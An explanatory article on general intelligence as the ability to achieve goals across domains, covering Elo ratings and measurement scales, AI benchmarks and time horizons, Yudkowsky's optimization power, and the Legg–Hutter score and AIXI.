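# General Intelligence as the Ability to Achieve Goals Across Domains, and Whether It Has a Ceiling

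## Intelligence, domains, winning and ceilings

One widely used definition of general intelligence is the ability to achieve goals across a wide range of domains, including unfamiliar ones. A domain, such as chess, protein structure or persuasion, is a class of tasks that share rules, objects or required knowledge. Researchers in artificial intelligence apply the definition to people, animals and machines, but they disagree about what should count as general intelligence and how to measure it. They also disagree about whether abilities in different domains rise together or a system gains skill in one at the expense of another, and about whether there is a ceiling, a level of performance that no system could pass, however well designed.

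### A chess program and a club player

Stockfish is a chess program whose developers say version 18 is stronger than any human, even on old or low-end hardware. An ordinary club player would lose every game to it, but she can also cook dinner, argue with her landlord, and pick up an unfamiliar card game after watching a couple of rounds. Stockfish can't do any of these things, nor can it play draughts, which uses the same board.

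Stockfish and the club player are both agents: they take in information about their situation and choose actions. An agent's environment is whatever it acts on and gets information from. Stockfish's environment is a chess position and an opponent's moves, while the club player's includes a kitchen, a landlord and much of a city. A goal is the outcome an agent chooses its actions to achieve. Saying that Stockfish has the goal of winning at chess means that it picks the moves it calculates to be best for winning, and doesn't imply that it wants to win.

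Capability is how well a system performs on a given task or in a given domain, and generality is how evenly that capability spreads across domains. Stockfish is extremely capable at chess but has almost no generality. The club player is modestly capable in nearly every domain, so by the definition above she is far more generally intelligent than Stockfish.

An agent's domain also limits which ways of reaching a goal it can find. The result of a real chess game depends partly on how well the opponent slept, so an unscrupulous person might telephone the opponent at three in the morning. Stockfish can only look for a better move, because it has no representation of telephones or sleep.

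Training adjusts a program's internal numbers, using examples or practice, until its outputs improve. The developers of the chess engine Stockfish, for example, train the network that judges positions on more than 100 billion positions evaluated by another engine. Inference is running the trained program to get an answer. Stockfish does this to evaluate positions while choosing a move, and on the fastest machines it searches over 500 million positions per second. Compute is the amount of calculation that training or inference takes. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare systems. A large language model is a program that has learned from huge quantities of text to predict what comes next, and as a result can translate, write code and hold a conversation.

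### What counts as winning

Winning means bringing about an intended outcome, whether or not there is an opponent. For example, the club player wins when the dinner turns out as she planned.

A single win is weak evidence of ability, since it may be luck. Luck matters more in poker and backgammon than in chess, and a beginner can win money from an expert in one evening but will go broke over a thousand. Ability is better judged by how reliably an agent achieves its goal over many attempts and in varied conditions.

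Wealth and strength also help agents achieve outcomes. A rich man who can't cook may eat better than the club player because he pays someone who can. To compare two agents' intelligence, one has to hold their resources roughly equal or consider how much each achieves with what it has. It is not always clear what counts as a resource and what counts as intelligence. Stockfish's hardware looks like a resource, as money is, but faster search also improves its play. This hardly matters when comparing Stockfish with humans, because it can beat them on cheap hardware.

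Winning in this sense also doesn't depend on whether the goal is worth having. A fraudster wins whenever a victim pays. If someone changed Stockfish's goal to getting itself checkmated as fast as possible, the same search would make it very good at that.

### Four kinds of ceiling

The rules of noughts and crosses set a ceiling on how well anyone can play, and a child can reach it. Two careful players always draw, and a player who never misses a win or a threat cannot improve further.

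Nobody can score above 100 percent on a school test, but that limit may lie only in the measure. Two pupils with full marks may know very different amounts, and a harder test would separate them. Physics sets a third kind of limit. For example, no signal travels faster than light, so distant parts of a large mind need some minimum time to exchange information.

Returns can also shrink without ever reaching zero. To halve the random error in a survey, a pollster needs four times as many respondents. A margin of three percentage points takes about 1,000 people, one and a half points takes about 4,000, and three quarters of a point takes about 16,000. Each extra respondent still reduces the error, but by less than the one before. Shrinking returns amount to a ceiling only if their total stays below some finite limit. Gains of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on never total more than 1, but gains of 1/2,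 1/3, 1/4 and so on eventually exceed any given total, even though they also shrink towards zero. Evidence that progress is getting harder therefore doesn't by itself show that there is a ceiling.

### Percentages and Elo ratings

How close is Stockfish to the ceiling of chess? The answer depends heavily on the scale. Chess players measure strength by Elo ratings, after the physicist and chess master Arpad Elo. The system counts a win as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0, and it predicts player A's average score against player B from the difference between their ratings, R:

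E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

Two players with equal ratings should each average half a point per game. A player rated 400 points higher than an opponent should score ten points for every one the opponent scores. After each game, a player's new rating is the old one plus K × (S − E), where S is the actual score, E is the expected score, and K is a constant, 10 for top players. A player rated 2800 gains less than one rating point by beating a player rated 2400, and drops about nine by losing.

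The same information can be expressed on other scales. The middle column of the table shows the player's strength relative to the opponent in the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of contests. Elo ratings are the logarithm of that strength, multiplied by a constant.

| Rating lead over a fixed opponent | Relative strength | Expected score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 50% |
| 400 | 10 | 90.9% |
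| 800 | 100 | 99.0% |
| 1,200 | 1,000 | 99.9% |

All three columns rank the players in the same order. The first rises steadily, the second rises faster and faster, and the third nearly reaches its limit after two steps. Someone who plotted only the third could report in good faith that chess ability was close to its maximum.

This works for any measure. If a score x starts at zero and can grow forever, x/(1 + x) rises whenever x rises but never reaches 1. Conversely, p/(1 − p) turns a fraction p into a number with no upper limit. So saying that intelligence is bounded or unbounded means nothing until someone names the scale. A system that is the best possible, such as a perfect player of noughts and crosses, remains the best under any rescaling that keeps the order. Such a rescaling changes only the distances between scores, and therefore the apparent headroom, which is the gap between present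 performance and the ceiling.

Friedel (2026), co-founder of the chess company ChessBase, predicts in *Will Elo 4000 ever be exceeded?* that no person or machine will ever pass a chess rating of about 4000. He reasons that chess is essentially a draw, so a player who calculates deeply enough can always get at least a draw. Beyond that depth, he argues, more compute doesn't help a player beat an opponent of similar strength.

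This is a sound enough argument that the quality of play has a ceiling, but the figure of 4000 is much shakier. *How to Catch a Chess Cheater*, written when engines were rated 3200 to 3300, reports that a model by the computer scientist Kenneth Regan put perfect play at 3600. Banks (2026), *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)*, has Stockfish 18 at 4093 on one list and 3829 on another. The two lists cover different variants of chess, both with shuffled starting positions, and each has its own pool of opponents. Elo ratings measure only differences within a pool. Magnus Carlsen led the human list in December 2026 with 2804, according to the Bulgarian sports site Sportal.bg in *Каруана отново е номер 2 в света, преднината на Карлсен е нищожна* (2026), but subtracting that from 4093 doesn't give Stockfish's lead over him.

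A rough calculation does rule out an infinite rating. Suppose a player chooses legal moves at random in a forty-move game, with about 35 legal choices at each move. If at least one choice always preserves the draw, the player has at least a 1 in 35^40 (roughly 1 in 10^62) chance of drawing with a perfect opponent. By the Elo formula, the gap between random and perfect play is then at most about 25,000 points, a limit that still allows ratings far above 4000.

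Perfect play also has no single rating. A player who never turns a drawn position into a lost one, but chooses at random among the moves that hold the draw, would probably drift into awkward positions, survive them, and draw with many opponents whom Stockfish beats. Such a player might have an unimpressive rating despite making no errors.

Even the gap between two engines depends on how people test them. Stockfish's developers measured a gain of up to 44 points for version 19 over version 18, which by the formula is a score of about 56 percent. But Gregory Lewis notes in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* (2026) that top engines draw so reliably from the normal starting position that tournament organisers now start them from lopsided ones. If games began from the normal position, the weaker engine might keep drawing.

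### Why capability has no natural unit

Chess ability is still relatively easy to measure, because being good at chess is almost the same as beating people at it. Lewis's main argument is that AI capability in general has no scale even that good.

The argument rests on a distinction between three kinds of scale. A ranking gives only the order. On an interval scale, such as degrees Celsius, equal steps are equal amounts, so going from 1 to 2 degrees is as much warming as going from 2 to 3. A ratio scale, such as kelvin, also has a true zero, which "twice as much" needs to make sense. Claims that AI is speeding up or levelling off therefore require at least an interval scale, while the claim that one system is twice as capable as another requires a ratio scale.

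A pupil who scores 6 out of 10 on a mathematics test isn't necessarily 50 percent better at mathematics than one who scores 4, even though test scores look like a ratio scale. Lewis locates the problem in two separate inferences, first from the score to what the test measures, and then from that to what we care about. Both inferences are reliable for sprinting, where someone who takes 20 seconds over 100 metres is about half as fast as a professional. They are less reliable for football, because footballing ability isn't proportional to running speed, even though running speed has a well-defined unit.

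One could apply Elo's method to a benchmark by treating each question as an opponent. A model that answers half the questions correctly has odds of 1 to 1, and a model that answers a third has odds of 1 to 2, so the first is twice as strong. Lewis accepts the arithmetic, but it measures strength at answering those questions, and inferring strength at mathematics from it is as uncertain as before. The method is not a perfect fit even for chess. The best engines would never lose to a human in any number of games, which would make them infinitely stronger by this measure, but few people would call them infinitely better at chess. They dominate largely because they don't make clear mistakes.

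FrontierMath, a benchmark of 300 hard mathematics problems, illustrates the difficulty. Vaintrob worries in *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* that a jump of 20 percentage points, or 60 problems, could reflect either a broad advance in mathematical skill or a single trick that 60 similar problems needed. Sometimes even the ranking of two models is in doubt. Suppose one model solves 40 percent of the ordinary problems and 20 percent of the hardest, and another solves 60 percent and 5 percent. Which model is better at mathematics depends on how much the hard problems should count, and the benchmark's designers have to choose a weighting.

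The best candidate for a natural unit is time. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates each model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human takes on tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. Minutes have a true zero and no upper limit. Vaintrob counts time horizons among the more natural measures. *Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions* describes them as a common scale that doesn't depend on the population tested but reduces every aspect of difficulty to a single number.

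Lewis replies that the length of a task does depend on who is timed. METR's own engineers were about ten times faster than its hired testers on tasks taken from maintaining METR's code. Lewis also points to two successive versions of Anthropic's model Claude Opus, which had horizons of 293 and 719 minutes. If capability is proportional to minutes, that one update was a bigger advance than all the progress from the start of computing to the earlier version. Using the logarithm of the horizon avoids this absurd result, but it also removes the exponential growth that made the measure striking.

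The second reply relies on an intuition about how large the update "really" was, and Lewis concedes that such intuitions may themselves be logarithmic, as our perception of loudness is. Even so, if the choice between minutes and the logarithm of minutes depends on intuition, the measurement hasn't settled it. Lewis leaves open that a future theory could settle it, much as thermodynamics eventually gave temperature a proper scale after a long period in which thermometers disagreed.

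Until then, the ranking of systems is usually fairly reliable, but the size of a step between them has to be judged by what it allows someone to do. Lewis contrasts an autopilot with a machine for making scientific discoveries. An autopilot that works 99 percent of the time is useless, so nearly all the value lies in the last fraction of a percent. A machine that made a major discovery on 1 percent of its attempts would transform science, and raising the rate further would matter less. Anyone who claims that intelligence has a ceiling therefore has to specify which outcomes stay out of reach, and for which systems. For example, no system, however intelligent, can force a win at noughts and crosses against a careful opponent or get a reply from the Moon in under two seconds.

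## General intelligence as the ability to achieve goals across domains

The best-known wording of the definition comes from the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who condensed some 70 earlier definitions into one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." In 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on the dangers of advanced AI, proposed a shorter version, "efficient cross-domain optimization", which differs mainly in accounting for the resources an agent uses. Yudkowsky also gave a way to measure success within a single domain, while Legg and Hutter turned their definition into a formal score over many environments.

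In *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* (2008), Yudkowsky argues that most other definitions of intelligence are inadequate. Of the 71 in Legg's catalogue, Yudkowsky sets aside the 53 from dictionaries and psychologists because they describe intelligence in terms of human faculties that they leave unexplained. IQ tests have a similar fault. If the Wright brothers had used a "Fly-Q" test normed on the average pigeon, they could have told a good pigeon from a poor one but would have learned nothing about lift. The other 18 definitions come from AI researchers, and some are close to Yudkowsky's own. Ray Kurzweil's includes limited resources, such as time, and Douglas Lenat and Edward Feigenbaum's involves quickly finding an adequate solution among an immense number of candidates.

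### What each word excludes

Defining intelligence as the ability to *achieve* goals excludes knowledge that never affects anything. If a metal box had worked out perfect chess but could never communicate a move, nobody could tell it from an ordinary metal box. A paralysed physicist can still count as intelligent, because *ability* can include what an agent would do if it had the means. Yudkowsky's example of something that deserves a low score is a thing that couldn't build a wooden wagon even if it wanted to and had hands.

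Requiring goals excludes things that merely have effects, such as floods. The goals needn't be the agent's own. A machine that worked out how its user could best get what they wanted would still be solving the problem.

Requiring an agent to achieve goals in *a wide range of environments*, or *cross-domain*, excludes specialists. Bees build hives and beavers build dams, but neither can do the other's job. A person who has watched both might build a dam with a honeycomb structure for extra strength. Shortcuts from outside the usual domain also count toward intelligence, such as telephoning a chess opponent at three in the morning or, in Yudkowsky's example, plucking the opponent's queen off the board.

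The word *efficient* matters most in judging natural selection, which produced the bee, the beaver and the human brain, and so gets results in many domains. It worked by trial and error over 3.85 billion years, in about 10^44 experiments by Yudkowsky's estimate. He thinks human engineers with the same time and number of trials would produce far better designs. If efficiency didn't matter, natural selection would be one of the most intelligent things known, and nothing could beat a program that tried every possibility.

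*Optimization* means bringing about outcomes that rank higher in order of preference. Yudkowsky tried to quantify this part.

### Optimization power in bits

Yudkowsky first described the measure in *Optimization* (2008) and went into its details in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). One lists every possible outcome and ranks them by the agent's own preferences. The next step is to find what share of them are at least as good as the one the agent achieved, and take minus the base-2 logarithm of that share:

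optimization power = −log₂ (outcomes at least as good as the one achieved ÷ all possible outcomes)

Suppose a taxi driver crossing a town passes ten junctions, with a choice of two roads at each. That makes 2^10, or 1,024, routes, all of which reach the destination. If the driver takes the fastest, only 1 route in 1,024 is at least as good, so the optimization power is 10 bits. The fourth fastest route scores 8 bits, because 4 in 1,024 is 1 in 256. A route halfway down the ranking scores 1 bit, and the slowest scores 0. Each extra bit halves the share of options that are at least as good as the one chosen, so at 20 bits that share is about one in a million.

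The measure needs only a ranking, so it can compare agents that want different things. An average of how satisfied each agent ends up couldn't do this, because utilities, the numbers that represent how strongly an agent prefers one outcome to another, have no natural unit or zero. Adding 3 to all of an agent's utilities or multiplying them all by 5 doesn't change its preferences.

But a ranking also leaves out how much better one outcome is than another. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) gives the example of an agent that gets the second best of three outcomes. This ought to score higher if the second is nearly as good as the best than if it is barely better than the worst, but it scores about 0.6 bits either way. Measuring every outcome's utility relative to the worst one might fix this, but then adding a bad enough outcome to the list, even one with no chance of happening, can push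 the score arbitrarily close to zero. The post ends without a formula that avoids both problems.

The result also depends on how we count the outcomes. Treating all 1,024 routes as equally likely compares the taxi driver with someone who turns at random, but real drivers follow signs. If a quarter of them take the fastest route anyway, taking it counts as only 2 bits. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* therefore replaces the plain count with a default distribution, which gives the probability of each outcome if the agent does nothing or acts in some standard way.

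A large number of bits doesn't mean that the problem was hard. In the comments on *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, Toby compares two ways to output ten million binary digits. In one, the digits must all be the same, and in the other they must form an MP3 file of a nice song. Only two strings meet the first condition, so meeting it is worth 9,999,999 bits. Vastly more strings meet the second, so it is worth fewer bits. Yet a few lines of code solve the first problem, while the second takes much more work. Yudkowsky replies that the first looks easy only because people see the pattern at once, and that it would be harder for a blind search with a tester that answers only yes or no. His reply is a fair defence of bits as a measure of how small the target was, but it implies that they don't measure how clever the agent had to be.

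### Dividing by the cost

Muehlhauser (2012) adopts optimization power divided by resources as a definition of intelligence, because two agents can get equal results using very different amounts of resources. For example, suppose one taxi driver finds the fastest of 1,024 routes after two seconds' thought, while another drives every route with a stopwatch, at 20 minutes each, which takes two weeks. Both score 10 bits of optimization power, but dividing by time gives the first driver 5 bits per second and the second about 0.000008.

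The result depends on which resource one divides by. Suppose a large computer finds the same route in a hundredth of a second but uses 1,000 joules of energy. It beats the quick driver by 200 to 1 per second but loses by 25 to 1 per joule, because the driver's brain runs on about 20 watts and used only 40 joules in two seconds. Neither comparison includes the years the driver spent learning the streets or the work of the computer's programmers.

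Simple division also gives higher scores to agents that stop early. Suppose an agent picks outcomes at random from a very large set and keeps the best. A single pick scores about 1.4 bits on average. The best of 1,024 picks scores about 10.8 bits, which is only 0.01 bits per pick. By this measure, an agent that picks once is over a hundred times as intelligent as one that picks 1,024 times.

Yudkowsky concedes in *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* that dividing optimization power by resources used is handwaving. If one mind gets 40 bits of optimization from a trillion arithmetic operations and another gets 80 bits from two trillion, their ratios are equal, but the second is probably the better design because it hit a target about a trillion times smaller with only twice the work. He falls back on a partial ordering, a ranking that leaves some pairs unranked. A mind that gets better results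 than another from the same resources is more intelligent, but if it also used more resources, the two may have no ranking.

### Hanson's objection

The economist Robin Hanson doubted that the measure was about intelligence. Commenting on *Measuring Optimization Power*, he asked what distinguishes it from wealth and power, which also help people achieve unlikely goals. He then argued that dividing by "resources" makes little sense because a system's output depends on many inputs and features, and someone has to identify which of them are its intelligence.

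Hanson suggested using a production function, a formula economists use to relate output to each input. A bakery's output, for example, depends on its flour, ovens, bakers and recipes. The owner can use the function to calculate how much more bread another oven would produce, but not to determine which inputs make up the bakery's skill.

*Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production* applies such a function to an AI that can either earn money to buy hardware or improve its own software. Its intelligence rises with S^α × H^β, where S is software, H is hardware, and the exponents represent how much each matters. The AI does best if it spends a share α/(α + β) of its effort on software, which is half if the exponents are equal. However, the model counts hardware as part of the AI's intelligence, whereas dividing by resources was meant to exclude it.

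A commenter on *Belief in Intelligence* (2008) replied to Hanson that wealth is outside the agent, while intelligence is inside. A banker who loses all her money is still as intelligent as she was before. The commenter admits that the boundary can be unclear, as when someone thinks well only after taking a certain drug. It is even less clear for a program that runs on rented computers.

Another reply, in the comments on *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, defines a resource as something an agent could use for several goals, but that is gone once spent on one of them. Money, time and compute fit this definition, but a good method doesn't, because using it doesn't use it up. Neither reply counts muscles as a resource, since they are inside the athlete and lifting a box doesn't use them up. To exclude muscles from intelligence, one has to add that intelligence lies in how an agent chooses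 its actions, not in how well its body carries them out.

Yudkowsky himself mostly answers by challenging production functions. Economists compare different inputs by their market prices, but prices only reflect the judgment of the people doing the valuing, which may be poor. Information is especially hard to price because a second copy of a file adds almost nothing to the first. Figures on what employers pay for a high IQ don't help much either, since they cover only differences between humans. To illustrate a larger difference, he asks how much anyone would pay a chimpanzee to run a hedge fund.

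These are real difficulties for Hanson's proposal, but they don't justify the division. Comparing minds at equal resources works better, because we can hold money, time and hardware fixed without deciding what each is worth. But one mind may do better with few resources and another with many, in which case neither is simply more intelligent.

### Hard cases

An asteroid on course for Earth could do more damage than any army, but it has no intelligence under this definition because it isn't pursuing a goal. If people nudge it off course, it doesn't steer back. This is clearly the right result, and it shows why the definition refers to goals rather than the size of an agent's effects.

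A tiger can steer toward a goal. If its prey dodges, it follows, and if the prey climbs a tree, it waits underneath. So it has some intelligence, but poisoned meat will defeat it because it can't learn about poison. A tiger can eat even a genius who is trapped in a pit without tools, but a genius with a week's warning would probably win. Ranking humans above tigers is credible, as long as the difference is treated as a matter of degree. Humans also fall for dangers they don't understand. Before the financial crisis of 2008, many bankers bought mortgage securities that they didn't understand, although a few investors saw the danger and bet against them.

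A pocket calculator is a good optimizer. When it multiplies two numbers correctly, it selects one eight-digit answer out of a hundred million, which is about 27 bits, using very little energy. It fails to count as highly intelligent only because the definition requires optimization across domains. Arithmetic is used in every domain, from baking to building bridges, but the user decides how to apply it in each one. The calculator cannot detect that a sum is the wrong one for the bridge. It therefore has almost no general intelligence, which seems right.

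Savants, people who have one outstanding ability alongside a serious disability, are less straightforward. Suppose someone can name the weekday of any date in history but can't live alone. This person is less generally intelligent than an ordinary adult under the definition, because daily life involves many domains and calendar calculation is only one. Many people would accept that, but they might be less comfortable if the ability were mathematics and the savant had transformed the subject. The ordinary adult would still count as more generally intelligent, unless the definition gave mathematics extra weight.

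A rich but foolish ruler gets palaces and banquets by giving orders, but almost anyone with the same treasury and army could get as much, so the ruler's intelligence is low. That is credible, though we rarely see two people rule with the same resources. A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* describes wealth as a way of outsourcing intelligence, as when someone buys a phone instead of designing one. But choosing whom to outsource to can take considerable intelligence, so a ruler who picks excellent ministers is harder to judge.

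Firms are an extreme case of outsourcing. A large engineering firm can achieve goals in law, finance and construction that no employee could achieve alone, so by Legg and Hutter's definition it is more intelligent than any of its employees. This is odd but defensible if the firm acts as one agent. If its departments keep undoing each other's work, so that the firm prefers plan A to B, B to C, and C to A, its plans have no ranking from which to count bits. Dividing by resources may also reverse the result, because a firm of ten thousand people may achieve less per hour of labor than its best engineer.

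An agent can also achieve its goal because its environment is easy. A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* imagines two buttons, one that produces the best possible world by the agent's own standards and one that produces a taco. The best world is a tiny target among all possible worlds, so pressing the first button scores a huge number of bits, even though it is no harder to press than the second. One solution is to count the available actions instead of the possible worlds. Choosing the right button out of two then scores 1 bit, a much more credible result.

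A default distribution also helps. Getting a taco is likely in Berkeley and unlikely in a desert, so an agent that gets one earns more bits in the desert. But the commenter points out that choosing the right default probabilities requires knowing what makes some tasks easier than others, which is close to what we wanted to learn from the measure. Testing the agent in many environments reduces the problem, because the environments are unlikely to all be easy in the same way.

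### Whether "intelligence" explains anything

If intelligence is the ability to win, saying that someone won because she was intelligent seems to explain nothing. *The Futility of Intelligence* (XiXiDu, 2012) makes a similar objection. It proposes replacing "intelligence" with "magic" in predictions about what a superhuman AI will do, and argues that the predictions would convey exactly as much as before.

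Yudkowsky had already given part of an answer in *Belief in Intelligence*. A passenger in a strange city can't predict which way a friend will turn at each junction on the way to the airport, but can be confident that they will arrive. A weak chess player can't guess the next move of former world champion Garry Kasparov, but can predict that he will beat an ordinary grandmaster. The belief in intelligence behind these predictions isn't empty, because they could turn out false. A commenter adds that this isn't mysterious, since a thermostat keeps a room at 20°C even though nobody can say in advance when the heating will come on.

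Hanson noted in the comments on *Optimization* that one could explain any behaviour as optimizing something if there were no limits on what preferences an agent might have. Yudkowsky's rule is to ascribe a goal only when doing so improves predictions enough to justify the added complexity. For example, if a coin always lands heads, there is no point in adding that it wants to.

Another reply, in the comments on *The Futility of Intelligence*, compares intelligence with speed. Saying that a cheetah won a race because it was fast is informative, because it might instead have had a head start. Similarly, saying that the Confederate general Robert E. Lee won battles because he was intelligent distinguishes him from a general who won because of more troops, better weapons or luck.

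A second commenter doubts that we can tell luck from skill so easily. A general of average ability has a 1 in 16 chance of winning four even battles in a row. Suppose skilled generals always win. Then a general who wins all four is 94 percent likely to be skilled if half of all generals are, but only 14 percent likely if one in a hundred is.

More victories would rule out luck, but to show that he was intelligent and not just good at tactics, the general would have to succeed at something else. The best answer to the charge of circularity is that calling an agent generally intelligent predicts success in domains that weren't part of the evidence. The second commenter suspects that such predictions often fail, since commanding an army and playing chess require mostly different knowledge. The first replies that a dog, a chimpanzee or a five-year-old would be bad at both, and at mathematics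 and cooking too, and that reading them a book on strategy wouldn't help. Both may be right, because a very large gap in intelligence shows up almost everywhere, while a small one may matter less than training.

### How much a system learns

Success in a new domain is better evidence of generality if the agent had to learn that domain first. In *Is "general intelligence" a meaningful concept?*, a page on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares advise readers to judge generality by how much a system learns rather than how much it knows. Humans can build moon rockets, but our distant ancestors never built any, so our genes can't contain the skill. We must have learned it with abilities that evolved for other purposes.

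Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate two kinds of learning with two newcomers to a town. Alice memorises the routes to the hardware store, the grocery store and her office, while Beth studies a map. Alice may be faster on her usual routes, but Beth can drive anywhere, avoid rush-hour traffic, and perhaps help plan the streets of another town. A test that covered only Alice's routes would not show Beth's advantage.

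Yudkowsky and Soares's focus on learning doesn't quite match Legg and Hutter's original definition. An agent that started out with all the knowledge it needed could achieve its goals in every domain without learning anything. It would be extremely intelligent by Legg and Hutter's definition but hardly general by Yudkowsky and Soares's test. The AI researcher François Chollet also focuses on learning, defining intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills. In practice the two approaches agree more often than this example suggests, because nobody can prepare an agent in advance for every unfamiliar domain. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that there is no mature formal theory of generality and that they can't precisely quantify "a wider range of environments".

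Generality is also different from human-level performance, although people easily confuse them because humans are the most general learners in nature. Humans evolved specialized adaptations for walking, throwing and outwitting one another, in addition to whatever lets us learn physics. An artificial mind might lack those adaptations and still learn a huge variety of domains, though less well than a person. A system can also be far better than humans in one domain and have almost no generality, like the chess program Stockfish. Generality comes in degrees. A variant of the algorithm behind AlphaGo, which beat the best human players at the board game Go, broke records in chess and played Atari video games very well. That method is therefore more general than the one behind Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Kasparov at chess.

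## The Legg–Hutter score and its highest possible value

In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Legg and Hutter turned their one-sentence definition of intelligence into a formula. The formula gives every agent a score between 0 and 1, and a theoretical agent called AIXI gets the highest score possible. Intelligence in this sense therefore has a ceiling, but the ceiling follows from how they built the formula, and no computer program can reach it.

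### The formula

In Legg and Hutter's setup, an agent and its environment take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward, a number that indicates how well the agent is doing, and the agent responds with an action. The agent's goal is to collect as much reward as possible. The setup uses rewards instead of verbal instructions because a test for all possible agents can't assume that they understand language. People train dogs with rewards for a similar reason, since they can't explain a trick to a dog in words.

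An agent's policy, π, is the rule by which it chooses each action, given everything that has happened so far. The score of a policy is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

The sum, Σ, covers every computable environment μ, meaning every environment a computer program could simulate, including those that involve chance. V(π, μ) is the average total reward that the policy π earns in μ. K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program for μ. The score weights each environment's reward by 2^(−K(μ)), so more complex environments count less.

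In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, someone tosses two coins, and the player wins a dollar by correctly guessing the number of heads. If the coins are fair, the best policy is to guess one head every round, which wins half the time. The environment includes both the coins and the payout rule, so it also determines the goal. Chess with a reward for being checkmated would be a different environment from ordinary chess.

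The total reward in each environment has to be bounded, because otherwise many of the totals would be infinite. Suppose one agent earns 0.9 in every round, while another earns 0.2 per round during 80 rounds of exploration and 1 per round after that. The first is ahead by 90 to 36 after 100 rounds, and the second by 936 to 900 after 1,000. If they play forever, both totals are infinite, so they can't be used to rank the agents. Without a bound, an environment with enormous rewards could also outweigh all the others in the score.

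One solution is to make each reward count for, say, 5 percent less than the one before. But then an agent has little reason to plan more than about 20 rounds ahead, and someone has to choose the percentage. Legg and Hutter instead include only environments whose total reward cannot exceed 1. The weights also add up to at most 1, which keeps the score between 0 and 1.

### Why simple environments count for more

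There are infinitely many computable environments, so they can't all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter base the weights on Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces something. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop can print it. Most random strings of that length have no program much shorter than themselves. The length depends on which computer runs the program, so one has to choose a reference machine. It must be universal, meaning that it can run any program that any other computer can.

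Each extra bit of program length halves an environment's weight. These weights are called the universal prior, and they quantify Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the facts. Asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8, most people say 10. But the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 for k = 1 to 4, and then 58 for k = 5. An agent that prefers simple patterns will do well on average under the universal prior, because simple environments have more weight.

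Complexity is different from difficulty. An environment with an intricate structure is still very easy if it gives the full reward whatever the agent does.

### A specialist and a generalist

Suppose there were only three environments, with complexities 1, 2 and 3. The specialist in the table plays a small board game perfectly but does poorly at everything else, while the generalist is mediocre at everything.

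| Environment | K | Weight | Specialist's reward | Generalist's reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pressing the left button pays | 1 | 1/2 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Switching buttons each time pays | 2 | 1/4 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Winning a small board game pays | 3 | 1/8 | 1.0 | 0.4 |

The specialist scores 0.05 + 0.05 + 0.125 = 0.225, and the generalist scores 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.05 = 0.35. With equal weights the specialist would win, because its average reward is 0.43 and the generalist's is 0.40. The specialist would also win, by about 0.56 to 0.35, if the board game had complexity 1 and the left button had complexity 3.

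The score doesn't always favour generality, though. It is a weighted total, so an agent can score highly without an even spread of ability. An agent that earned the full reward for pressing the left button and nothing anywhere else would score 0.5, more than the generalist.

Real environments have much longer programs, so their weights can differ hugely. An environment whose program is 100 bits longer than another's gets about 10^30 times less weight. Legg and Hutter therefore rank the chess computer Deep Blue below a very basic learner, which keeps a table of the reward each action has brought after each observation. This learner takes the best action so far 90 percent of the time and a random one otherwise. It can't learn to switch buttons each time because it ignores its own last action, so a version with a longer memory would rank higher still.

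### How AIXI works

Hutter described AIXI in 2000, and Legg and Hutter later derived the score from it. AIXI extends Solomonoff induction, a method of predicting sequences that the mathematician Ray Solomonoff first described in 1964. AIXI treats every computable environment as a hypothesis about the world it is in, and gives each one the weight 2^(−K) before making any observations.

It then updates these weights by Bayes' rule, multiplying each one by the probability of what happened under that hypothesis. Suppose there are only two hypotheses in the coin game. The first is that both coins are fair, with complexity 1 and weight 1/2. The second is that both coins have heads on each side, with complexity 4 and weight 1/16. If the first toss gives two heads, which fair coins do a quarter of the time, the first weight falls to 1/8 and the second stays at 1/16. The probability that the coins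 are fair drops from 8/9 to 2/3.

Finally, AIXI picks the action with the highest expected reward over the remaining hypotheses. Before the toss, guessing one head was worth 44 cents on average and guessing two heads 33 cents. After the toss, guessing one head is worth 33 cents and guessing two heads 50 cents, so AIXI switches to guessing two heads.

In this game a guess doesn't affect later tosses, but in most environments AIXI has to plan further ahead. In another of Legg and Hutter's examples, an agent can rest at the bottom of a playground slide for a small reward, or climb up for no reward and slide down in the next round for a larger one. Resting for the first two rounds earns a total reward of 1/32 + 1/64 = 3/64, while climbing and then sliding earns 1/4. An agent that considers only the next reward never chooses to climb. AIXI considers every possible sequence of future actions and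 responses, each weighted by its probability. It therefore also tries an unfamiliar action if it expects the information to bring more reward later than it gives up now.

AIXI can also pursue goals other than reward. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) replaces the sum of rewards with a utility function, which assigns a value to each complete history. The function has to be continuous to guarantee that a best policy exists, which roughly means that the distant future can make only a small difference to the value. Otherwise there may be no best policy, as with a button that gives more utility the later the agent presses it, but none if the agent never does. Whichever round the agent plans to press it in, waiting one more round would be better.

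### The best average, not the best result everywhere

An agent's Legg–Hutter score is the reward it can expect in an environment chosen at random, using the weights in the universal prior. AIXI assumes its environment was chosen this way and picks its actions to maximise expected reward, so no other policy can score higher. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) notes that this is unsurprising, given how Legg and Hutter defined the score.

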